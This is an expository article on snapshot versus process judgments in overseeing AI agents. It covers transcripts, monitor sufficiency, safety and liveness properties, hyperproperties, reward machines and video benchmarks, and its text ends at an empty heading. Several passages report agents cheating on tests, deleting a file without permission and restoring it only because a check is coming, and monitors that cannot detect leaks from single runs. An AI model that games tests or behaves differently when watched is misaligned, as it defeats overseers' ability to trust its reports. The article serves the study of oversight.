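# Snapshot Judgments and Process Judgments in AI Oversight

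## What a judge of AI behaviour can be shown

Snapshot judgments and process judgments are two ways of assessing what an AI system has done. A snapshot judgment is based on a single moment, usually the last, such as the final image of a video, the final reply in a conversation, or the contents of a database once the system has stopped. A process judgment is based on how a run unfolded over time. The judge in either case may be a person, a language model with marking instructions, or an ordinary computer program. The choice between snapshot and process judgments matters most for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a company's booking software. An agent can reach the same end point by very different routes, some of which its user might have refused.

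### States, trajectories, transcripts and views

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to the field, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is a partial description. An action is what the agent does next, and a trajectory, or run, is the whole sequence of states and actions, written τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). In practice, "the world" means whatever the task involves, such as a robot arm and the table in front of it, or a folder of files and the people who use it.

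A transcript is the written record of an agent's run. It typically includes the initial instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and the results those tools return, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a post by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. It helps to distinguish the transcript from the trajectory, which is what happened during the run, because the logging software may not record everything. For example, a file can disappear from a disk without any record of it in the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two terms as synonyms.

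Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may finish by telling its user that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The final reply and the final state are therefore different snapshots, and they may not match.

A judge's view is the part of a trajectory it gets to see. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) describes a judge as turning a view into a verdict. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, one judge reads every step of a run, while another, the outcome judge, reads only the customer's request and the final reply. If two runs look identical in a judge's view, the judge has no grounds for giving them different verdicts, however careful it is. The choice of view also affects reported success rates. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software,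 marking only the final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four systems, compared with marking the reply, the state and the trajectory together.

### What the judgments are for

Some judgments are used to train the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pieces of behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the system is trained to get high scores from the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with very little human time. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, and across the paper's experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model applies what it learned from those few comparisons to the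 rest of the agent's behaviour, so it also extends any mistakes people made because the clips they compared left something out.

Evaluators also judge systems before release, and usually report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The AI Security Institute points out that agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the institute's American government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes how staff search transcripts with AI tools to find and fix cases in which models had cheated on tests.

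Developers also review live agents by monitoring errors and reading samples of conversations. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" for any automated search through such records, from keyword matching to a language model given a question to answer. A scanner can work while the agent is running or after it has stopped.

### The deleted file

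Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a shared folder. Partway through, the assistant deletes a budget file. Before finishing, it restores the file from a backup, with the same contents and the same date as before. The folder keeps no log of changes. A reviewer might now want to know:

- Is the file there now?
- Was it ever missing?
- Had the user allowed the deletion beforehand?
- Would the assistant have restored the file had nobody been going to look?

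Whether the file is there now is a fact about the current state, but whether it was ever missing depends on the trajectory, which includes every moment between the beginning and the end. Permission is a history-dependent property, because the same deletion can be acceptable or not depending on what came before it. What the assistant would have done unobserved is a counterfactual property. It concerns what would have happened under other conditions, so no moment of the actual run contains it.

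Four possible runs show how little the final folder reveals.

| Run | File there at the end? | Ever missing? | Deletion allowed beforehand? | Would restore it unobserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant never touches the file | Yes | No | No deletion | Nothing to restore |
| It deletes the file with permission, then restores it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It deletes the file without permission, then restores it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
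| It deletes the file without permission, then restores it only because someone will check | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Somebody who opens the folder at the end can tell only that the file is there, whatever happened earlier. That may be all the user cares about. But a colleague who needed the budget during those ten minutes would have found nothing, and an assistant that deletes files without asking may not have a backup next time.

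A judge can tell more from a full transcript. It shows whether the assistant deleted the file and, provided any permission is recorded in it, whether the deletion was permitted. The two unpermitted runs are harder to tell apart because their transcripts can be identical. If the assistant's written reasoning mentions the coming check, that is evidence about why it restored the file, though it might have restored it anyway.

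### Duration, visibility and the unit of verdict

Evaluations of AI behaviour differ in how much time the evidence covers, how much of each moment the judge can see, and whether the judge gives a verdict on each step or on the run as a whole. These are separate matters, though people often talk about "more" or "less" evidence as if it lay on one scale from a still image to a complete record.

The behaviour a judge sees may vary in duration, from one frame or a clip to an entire run or several runs side by side. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips lasting between one and two seconds. A recording of the assistant's last few actions might show the budget file being restored but leave out the earlier message that allowed its deletion.

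Some facts about an agent's behaviour do not appear in a recording, however long it is. The simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues borrowed normally penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. A person watching a video cannot see torque directly, so the researchers removed that penalty. Text conversations can also leave out relevant facts. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The simulated customer receives the entire conversation but none of the agent's exchanges with the database, so it cannot check whether the agent has updated a reservation as claimed.

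Transcripts vary in the same way. Almost all of them include the messages and tool calls, as Dubois and colleagues note, but only some models and set-ups make the model's reasoning available, and only some logs record file operations or network requests. Missing instructions can impair a judgment as much as missing actions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) stress in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a reader needs to see everything an agent had been told before deciding whether it took an illegitimate shortcut.

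A single state can also hold an accurate account of the past. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the Git history, a stored record of code changes, left by earlier attempts. Anthropic considered this a flaw in the test, but test designers can also use such records deliberately. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent must fix a login flaw, and one check searches the final security log for an entry showing a blocked login. If the shared folder had kept a similar log that the assistant could not edit, its final state would have shown that the budget file was once missing.

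The remaining difference is how much each verdict covers. Dubois and colleagues distinguish questions about one message, about one transcript and about a whole population of transcripts. A judge that goes step by step may or may not see the whole process, and two recent designs differ on this. Mohammadi's step-checking judge reads the complete run, then returns one verdict on it and names the step that failed. The method in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) first examines each step of a phone-operating agent separately. A model receives the overall task, one screenshot and the action taken, and must describe what it sees without guessing at anything missing. The method then aggregates the results into an assessment of the run. A model working this way could describe the deletion of the budget file perfectly without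 having seen the permission. The permission would count only if the aggregation connected it to the deletion.

### The case for snapshots

One reason to judge by the end state is that reading transcripts is expensive. In one exercise, the AI Security Institute ran agents based on nine models through 71 hacking tasks, which produced 6,390 attempts, many with transcripts as long as a novel. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read such records, but they acknowledge the objection that repeated passes over million-token transcripts (a token is a word or part of one) can cost too much, and that the money might be better spent on more tasks. They reply that reading a few transcripts closely yields more information than additional runs do. That may well be right for finding out why an agent fails, but close reading is less help to someone who has to mark several thousand attempts by the next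 day.

A program can often assign those marks from the end state. τ-bench calculates its reward by multiplying two checks, each scored 0 or 1. The first is whether the final database matches a prepared goal state, and the second is whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and will choose whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of that bottle to the right credit card and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues call this reward "fast to compute and faithful". They first had to rewrite the customers' instructions until each task allowed only one correct database. For the shop tasks, they ran an agent more than 40 times on each task and inspected those with low success rates.

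Even so, a program applies a mistaken goal state as consistently as a correct one. Kirgis and colleagues later examined the 50 airline tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. When those tasks were removed, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, counting a task as passed only if the model succeeded on all five attempts. They found the faults by reading transcripts, so in this case checking the snapshot judgment required a process judgment.

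Another advantage of snapshots is that they don't favour one good way of doing a task over another. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, define final-state evaluation as counting many different trajectories as correct so long as they reach the target state. Checks on the route tend to lose this advantage. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises evaluators that compare a run with a single reference path for penalising legitimate alternatives. Anthropic found that agents regularly take valid approaches nobody had anticipated, so it advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

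Judging only the outcome is neutral about how a model reaches it, but someone still has to define which outcome counts as success. Anthropic describes a case in which that definition was flawed. Its model Opus 4.5 failed a test as written because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

Processes, like snapshots, can be checked with little effort. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares several benchmarks, including ToolSandbox, which tests for intermediate milestones and forbidden events as well as the final state. A program could likewise flag any deletion made without prior permission. But somebody must think of the forbidden events beforehand, and must not forbid so much that harmless routes fail.

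There is also a principled argument for looking only at results, which Kirgis and colleagues summarise as "a win is a win". On this view, an agent that succeeds by an unexpected shortcut has shown capability, and evaluators should not prescribe methods. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave in use, so it should detect dangerous steps even when the result is correct. The argument for looking only at results still holds when people want only the result and the method can't harm anyone, as with sorting a private list.

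In customer service, by contrast, an agent can reach the required end state by breaking a rule on the way, which researchers call a corrupt success. Yao and colleagues note that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because the agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The shop's policy requires that confirmation, but the database looks the same with or without it.

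## Properties of states, of runs and of sets of runs

Opening a folder cannot show whether a file was missing from it ten minutes ago, because runs with different histories can leave the same folder behind. The same reasoning covers any judge and any yes-or-no question about a run. Write τ for a run, V(τ) for what the judge sees of it and P(τ) for the true answer. The judge can always be right only if, for every two possible runs τ and τ′,

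V(τ) = V(τ′) implies P(τ) = P(τ′).

A judge can be reliably correct only if runs that look the same to it have the same answer. We call this the sufficiency condition. If two runs look the same but have different answers, the judge has only the view to go on, so it gives both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. A judge that tosses a coin may give them different verdicts, but it can't reliably give the right ones. When the condition holds, each view corresponds to exactly one answer, so a correct verdict is possible, though a careless judge may still get it wrong.

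In the budget file example, the final folder meets the condition only for the question of whether the file is there now. A transcript of every message and file operation also meets it for the questions of whether the file was ever missing and whether the user had allowed the deletion. The transcript does not meet it for the question of what the assistant would have done unobserved.

The condition concerns what a judge can always decide, but a judge may be able to decide more in a particular case. For example, if the budget file is absent at the end, the reviewer knows that it has gone missing without reading any transcript. Under the definition of knowledge in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), an observer knows something about a run if it is true of every run that looks the same to the observer.

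A judge can also do better than guessing without being certain. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an upper limit on how much better:

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

Accuracy here is the average of the share of faulty runs that the judge blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves. P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of what the judge sees in clean and faulty runs, respectively. TV, the total variation distance between them, ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.4, for example, no judge can exceed 70% accuracy, and at 0 no judge can do better than chance. Xu states the limit for judges that read one transcript, but the proof uses only the fact that the verdict depends on what the judge sees.

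### From one state to one run

Some questions are about a single state, such as whether the budget file is in the folder now. To answer one, a judge needs to see only the relevant part of that state, not any earlier state. τ-bench does this kind of check when it compares the final database with a goal state.

Other questions concern the order of events. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The final state may be the same whether the system writes before or after reading, but only writing after reading breaks the rule. Formally, a property of runs is the set of runs that satisfy it, and a system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

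Computer scientists divide properties of runs into safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Safety in this technical sense need not involve danger. For example, serving customers in the order they arrive is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction precise in terms of what can be determined from the beginning of a run.

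- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

"Never delete a file without permission" is a safety property. Once the assistant deletes a file without permission, it has broken the rule for good, even if it later restores the file. "Restore every file you delete" is a liveness property, because however long a file has been gone, the assistant might still restore it. Someone monitoring a live run can therefore catch an unpermitted deletion, but cannot conclude, while the run continues, that the assistant has failed to restore a file. Adding a deadline, as in "Restore every deleted file within ten minutes", makes the rule a safety property. If a file is still missing when the ten minutes are up, the assistant has broken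 the rule, and the monitor can detect this during the run.

Finished runs are easier to judge. Alpern and Schneider model a stopped program as repeating its last state forever. In that model, a file missing at the end stays missing, so the reviewer can say that the assistant broke the rule.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. The safety part of "Wait for approval, then send the message" forbids sending too early, and the liveness part requires that the message eventually goes out. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P of runs splits into a safety part and a liveness part. A beginning is fatal if no continuation of it satisfies P. The safety part consists of all runs with no fatal beginning. The liveness part consists of the runs that satisfy P, together with all runs that have a fatal beginning. Only the runs that satisfy P belong to both. The liveness part meets the definition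 of liveness because every beginning has a continuation in it. If the beginning is not fatal, some continuation satisfies P, and if it is fatal, all its continuations are included. In practice, an evaluator can watch for safety violations during a run and leave the liveness part until the run is over.

### From one run to many

Some requirements can't be judged from a single run, even with a complete record of it. Clarkson and Schneider named these requirements hyperproperties, and one of their examples is a limit on a service's mean response time across all its runs. One slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough to keep the mean within the limit. A property of runs is a set of runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, each containing all the runs of a system that meets the requirement.

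A classic example from computer security is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982 for systems that handle secrets. Under their definition, removing everything done by users with access to secrets must not change what other users see. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) gives a simpler version, in which any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs.

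1. Divide the inputs into secret and public ones, and note which outputs an outsider can see.
2. Run the system and record those outputs.
3. Run it again with the same public inputs but a different secret.
4. Compare the two sets of outputs. If they differ, and chance plays no part in the system, the secret has affected what the outsider sees.

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives a small program that fails this test. The program sets a public output l to 1 if a secret number h is 0, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge sees one run, in which h is 0 and l is 1. A program that always sets l to 1 leaks nothing, but it would produce the same run. The judge therefore cannot tell which program it is seeing, even though it can see the secret. A second run with h equal to 5 distinguishes the programs, because the leaky one outputs 0 and the harmless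 one outputs 1.

A tester can prove a leak with two runs, but can rule one out by comparing runs only after covering every possible input. Finkbeiner surveys algorithms that can establish noninterference by examining a complete mathematical model of a system, but the judge of an AI agent usually has only a sample of its runs.

An agent can break a rule of this kind without doing anything wrong in any one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is busy but not why. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers colleagues slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so either offer is acceptable. But if the offer depends on why the user is busy, a colleague who learned the pattern could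 work out when the user has an interview.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges runs one at a time cannot catch this without false alarms. Their rule compares runs with one another, and a run compared only with itself always complies. A monitor that never flags a compliant run must therefore let every run through. The alternative is to accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message the assistant sends after reading the reason for an appointment, which would make the assistant bad at scheduling.

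Nine language models also judged the leaking runs one action at a time, in ten versions of the scenario with three trials each. Eight never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of the 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials with no leak. All nine blocked an obviously forbidden forwarding of data every time, so they were not simply lenient. When they saw both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick in 17. The first test covered only judgments of single actions, while the theorem also covers judgments of complete runs.

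Xu tested whether a judge could supply the missing run by imagining it. In the experiment, an assistant serves several customers. When one of them asks for a personal detail, the assistant may answer with another customer's. The experiment draws both customers' details at random from the same four plausible values, so a transcript with a leak looks just like one without. In one condition, the monitor also sees a second run, which repeats the request after changing only the other customer's data. The table gives average accuracy, where chance is 50%.

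| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Explicit comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagining the second run) |
| A second run, actually carried out | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored detail | 68.2% | 100% |

Having the models imagine the value did not help. Their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. Xu found a similar pattern for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with whatever opinion its user expresses. With one transcript, the monitors averaged 49.6%. Adding a second run with the opinion reversed, along with the rule, raised the average to 83.9%, though one model stayed at 50%.

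The difference between the two columns shows that the sufficiency condition sets only a ceiling on performance. Even with the right evidence, the models did much better when they were told what to compare. In another test, one transcript was enough to detect the leak because the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, while nine language models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%. Newer models may do better on such cases, but no improvement in models can raise the 50% scores on transcripts that look the same with and without a leak.

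Whether a view is sufficient is also easy to misjudge. In an earlier version of Xu's cases, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the monitors a clue. Two language models had nevertheless certified that nobody could decide those cases from one transcript.

Comparing runs also has problems. An agent that chooses at random among free slots will often offer different ones from run to run. Xu calculates that detecting a difference of size ε between two distributions of responses takes on the order of 1/ε² repetitions, so if a secret shifts the odds by one percentage point, a tester may need about ten thousand. The tester must also decide which differences count. When monitors compared only the detail that the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they counted any difference,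 they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

### Putting the past into the state

One might object that the distinction between states and runs is artificial, because a complete description of the present could include whatever matters about the past.

A checker for the rule "never send before approval" needs to store only one bit, which is 0 until somebody approves and 1 afterwards. The checker is therefore a two-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads events.

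| Bit before | Event | Bit after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approval | 1 | Fine |
| 0 | Send | 0 | Violation |
| 1 | Approval | 1 | Fine |
| 1 | Send | 1 | Fine |

Other events leave the bit unchanged. The checker doesn't need to store who approved, when, or anything else about the run. If each approval covers only one message, the bit goes back to 0 after a send, and one bit is still enough. Someone who arrives after the run also needs a record of whether any violation occurred, because a late approval sets the bit to 1 and hides an earlier violation.

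In reinforcement learning, this device is called a reward machine. It is an automaton that reads labels describing the environment and outputs a reward at each step. In an example from *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), an agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without meeting an obstacle. Arriving without the coffee earns no reward, so the agent's position alone does not determine the reward. The machine changes state when the agent reaches the coffee, and outputs the reward when the agent then reaches the office. As *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains, the reward depends only on the joint state of the environment and the machine, so the history is no longer needed once that joint state is treated as the state.

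The objection is therefore right about properties of single runs. If the state contained a copy of everything that had happened so far, the judge could answer any question about a finished run from its last state. But the judge has to be able to see the recorded information. The shop's database in τ-bench, for example, has no field for whether the customer confirmed a return, so somebody would have to add one before the agent started work.

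The judge also has to be able to trust the record. In one version of the coffee example, a faulty sensor reports an obstacle on the square where the coffee is. The reward machine moves to its failure state and gives no reward for the delivery, although the agent did everything right. Verginis and colleagues point out that, with the sensor errors in their example, no reward machine that reads the sensor's labels could give the correct rewards. An approval bit can be wrong in the same way, and the problem is worse if the agent can write to the file that holds it.

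A larger state also doesn't turn a property of many runs into a property of one. The scheduling assistant's state could include its user's entire diary and every message it has sent, but not what the assistant would offer for a different kind of appointment. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) uses a technique called self-composition, which runs two copies of a system side by side and treats them as one larger system. A property of pairs of runs then becomes a property of single runs of the larger system, but each of those contains two runs of the original, so the judge is still comparing two. A monitor can do something similar over time by storing earlier runs and checking each new one against them, as Finkbeiner describes, but the stored runs are then part of the monitor's memory and not of any one run.

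### Rewards computed state by state

All this affects training, because reinforcement learning typically uses Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. The value of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …,

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Most research on learning from human feedback makes the same assumption about the people who give the feedback, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

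*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three classes of task that Markovian rewards mostly cannot express. In the paper, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies, or rules for choosing actions, correctly. Ranking the best policy first is not enough, because training rarely finds that policy and the reward has to rank the imperfect ones that training does find. Under the weaker standard, the question of what Markovian rewards can express is almost trivial, since for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward makes it the best.

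Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can replace the several rewards of a multi-objective task only if the aim is to maximise a weighted sum of them. This rules out aims such as doing as well as possible on the worst-performing objective. Suppose an assistant serves two departments and tosses a coin each morning to decide which one to help all day. It treats them equally on average, although each day is lopsided. Remembering more about a day would not help a judge who sees only that day, because the aim concerns averages over many runs (here, days), as a limit on mean response time does.

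In a risk-sensitive task, a cautious user might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model caution with a curved utility function, under which each additional unit is worth less than the last. Skalse and Abate show that, when γ is at least 0.5, no second Markovian reward can reproduce such a curve for all runs. A second reward that ranks runs in the same order as the original can only rescale their totals or add a constant, and neither makes an agent more cautious. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already gained, so remembering a running total would help here.

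Modal tasks concern what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. A robot that enters a storeroom obeys this rule if the door opens from the inside and breaks it if the door locks behind it, but a reward attached to being in the storeroom has to be the same in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove that for any one known environment some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but that no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. They consider the first result of little use because the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can return. Such a list may be feasible for a small, fixed environment.

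A judge with a complete record faces the same difficulty. If the robot never tries the storeroom door, its run is the same whether or not the door would have opened, so the judge needs to know about the building as well as the run. Whether the assistant could have restored the budget file at the moment of deletion depends on whether a usable backup existed, which a transcript might not show.

These are results about expressing a task exactly. Skalse and Abate leave open how much goes wrong when a Markovian reward only approximates one.

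### Learning rewards that depend on history

A designer who knows what matters about the past can write a reward machine by hand. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tried to learn what matters from scores for whole runs. They assume that the score is a sum of rewards for each step, and that each reward depends on a hidden state h as well as the visible state and action:

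G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The function δ updates the hidden state after each step. The training data doesn't specify what the hidden state should store or what any step was worth, so the reward model must learn both from the totals. Its main component is an LSTM, a type of neural network that passes a list of numbers from one step to the next.

In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a flat area and earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The visible state contains the agent's position but not whether it has the key. A model without memory predicted the scores with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the LSTM design that did best overall. When the researchers plotted that design's hidden states, they formed separate groups depending on whether the agent had the key, so the model had learned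 to track this. Other tasks required tracking more than a yes-or-no fact. In one, the size of the reward depended on how long the agent had spent in a charging zone.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the learned hidden state as an extra input. With the best reward model, these agents performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden state, and they did better on two of the five tasks. Agents given the true reward but no hidden state performed poorly, because they could not remember the earlier events on which the reward depended.

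The scores in these experiments came from programs, not people. To imitate human error, the researchers swapped scores between runs. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the scores before their best model did as badly as the memoryless one with perfect scores. People's mistakes may be less random than these swaps. Early and colleagues note that a hidden state could represent a person's biases as well as relevant facts about the run, and a model that reproduced those biases would count as accurate.

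Later work also drops the Markov assumption. According to the survey of human feedback, Kim and colleagues did so in 2023 by using a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict people's preferences. Other researchers try to recover an explicit reward machine. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* does this from an expert's demonstrations, and its data must include the relevant history as well as the expert's states and actions. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses sequences of states.

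A reward model with memory still depends on what its labellers could see. Labellers who scored the scheduling assistant's runs one at a time would have no reason to mark any of them down, so a reward model trained on their scores could not learn to penalise the leak.

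## What a single image can settle: evidence from video and robots

Researchers can change what a judge sees of a video by removing or reordering its frames (the still images that make it up) while keeping the question the same. If a model answers equally well from one frame and from the whole recording, either the question is about a single state, or it is about a change over time that the model cannot follow.

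### One frame, shuffled frames and the full video

An early result suggested that many video tests mainly tested understanding of still images. Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, trained a model on one randomly chosen frame from each video. At test time it received at least 12 frames per video, but it had never learned how one frame follows from another. In one test of matching videos to written descriptions, it ranked the right video first 53.9% of the time, compared with 42.8% for an earlier system trained on 64 frames per video. On another data set, the earlier system led by 42.0% to 41.5%.

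Lei and colleagues concluded that popular data sets had a "static appearance bias", meaning that objects and scenery were usually enough to identify the right answer. For example, a description of people flying kites on a beach matches almost any frame of the video it describes. They proposed harder tests using short clips of actions such as throwing something in the air and catching it. A still image of keys in mid-air does not show whether anyone catches them.

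*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, removes the static clues by design. It has 600 items, each with two videos and two questions. The videos in a pair show the same objects in the same place and differ only in what happens over time. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each question has a different correct answer for each video.

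This design limits how well a model can score without following events. A model that cannot tell the videos apart, and so gives the same answer for both, gets exactly half the answers right. Li and colleagues' main measure is the share of items with all four answers right. Such a model scores zero on this measure, while random guessing scores about 6%.

The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 76.2% of individual questions correctly but got only 48.2% of complete items right, compared with 98.2% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 59.2% of individual questions correctly but got only 13.6% of complete items right. Both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did better at recognising events than at judging how they unfolded, for example how fast or how forcefully. The models normally received one frame per second, which could miss a quick movement, but Li and colleagues found that performance stayed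 poor with more frames or more reasoning. Newer models may have narrowed the gap with people.

Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, measures how much of a video score depends on time at all. The study gives vision-language models, which take images or video along with text, the same questions with different amounts of evidence:

- blank frames, which leave only the wording of the question and the answer options, plus the time written beside each frame;
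- one frame repeated, which adds the objects, the setting and their appearance at that moment;
- all the frames in random order;
- the full video.

Rahman then calculates two differences:

multi-frame gain = accuracy on the full video − accuracy on one frame

order gain = accuracy on the full video − accuracy on shuffled frames

The results below are for TempCompass, a set of 1,580 multiple-choice questions about 410 videos. They are averages for two model families, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, in percentage points.

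| Subject of the question | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order gain, Molmo2 | Order gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an object's appearance | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Type of action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

If a clip shows a background changing from pink to blue, the same clip played backwards shows it changing from blue to pink. Both versions contain the same frames, so no judge can tell them apart once the frames are shuffled. Models need several frames to answer questions about speed, but the order hardly matters, perhaps because frames in any order still show how far something has moved.

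The questions about actions reveal little about how well a model understands time. Models score close to the maximum on them, but they also answer about half correctly when shown only blank frames, compared with 29% by chance. A high overall score on a video test can therefore include many points that a model earned from the answer options or a single image.

The choice of frame also affects the results. For questions about the order of events, the single frame was the first one, which tends to show which event came first. This is why the multi-frame gain for those questions is smaller than the order gain.

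Even when a question depends on order, two models can get the order from different sources. A model may receive it through the sequence of images, times written as text before each frame, and position numbers the software attaches to each frame. Rahman played clips backwards but left the position numbers running forwards. When asked which way something was moving, the larger Qwen3-VL model gave the direction shown in the reversed images 65% of the time, while the larger Molmo2 model gave the direction in the original clips 67% of the time. When the position numbers matched the reversed images, Molmo2 usually gave the reversed direction correctly.

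Such conflicts are artificial, and Rahman does not use them to estimate ordinary failure rates. But the two models gained about equally from seeing the full video, so the usual checks would have rated them the same. Removing the written times hurt Molmo2 more than Qwen3-VL, but among the questions each model could answer only with the times present, reversing the times hurt Qwen3-VL more.

Models also tend to assume that events run in their usual direction. Rahman showed seven models 95 reversed clips with no conflicting information. In one, a time-lapse of a building going up looks like a demolition, yet models said the building was "being constructed". For six of the seven models, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers would have been right for the original clip, compared with about 37% if the errors had been random. A similar assumption would be a problem in a model that judges robots, because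 robots often undo their own progress.

### Tasks defined by an end and tasks defined by a manner

Whether a final image can show if a robot succeeded depends on the instruction. *MotIF* (2024) notes that a judge can assess some tasks, such as picking up an apple, from the final state, but that many others require seeing the robot's full motion. The table compares several kinds of instructions, assuming the camera has a clear view.

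| Instruction | What the last image can show | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the shelf | Whether the cup is on the shelf | Nothing the instruction asks about |
| Stir the pot three times | Whether the spoon is in the pot | How many times it went round |
| Put the corn in the pot, then put the lid on | Whether the lid is on | Whether the corn is inside, if the lid is opaque |
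| Pour the water without spilling any | How full the glass is, and any puddle | Whether water ran off the table or the robot wiped it up |
| Move the computer mouse while avoiding the vase | Where the mouse is | Whether the arm brushed against the vase |

Like a final check for a missing file, a final image can prove some failures but cannot confirm success. A puddle on the table proves that the robot spilled water, but if the table is dry, the robot may still have spilled some earlier.

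An instruction may leave out things its author cares about. Somebody who asks a robot to put a cup on the shelf probably also wants the glasses beside it left alone. If the robot knocked one over and stood it up again, the last image would not show the fall, as with the restored budget file.

A single image can contain some of the missing history if somebody adds it. *MotIF* tracks selected points through a recording and draws their paths over the final image, so that a model can see the route as well as the destination. It fine-tunes vision-language models (trains them further) on such images, using a data set of 653 human and 369 robot demonstrations. Like the approval bit described earlier, the drawing stores only what its designer chose to record. A line tracing the arm's path could show that the arm went around the vase, but not that water dripped from the glass it was carrying.

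### Reward models that compare images or read recordings

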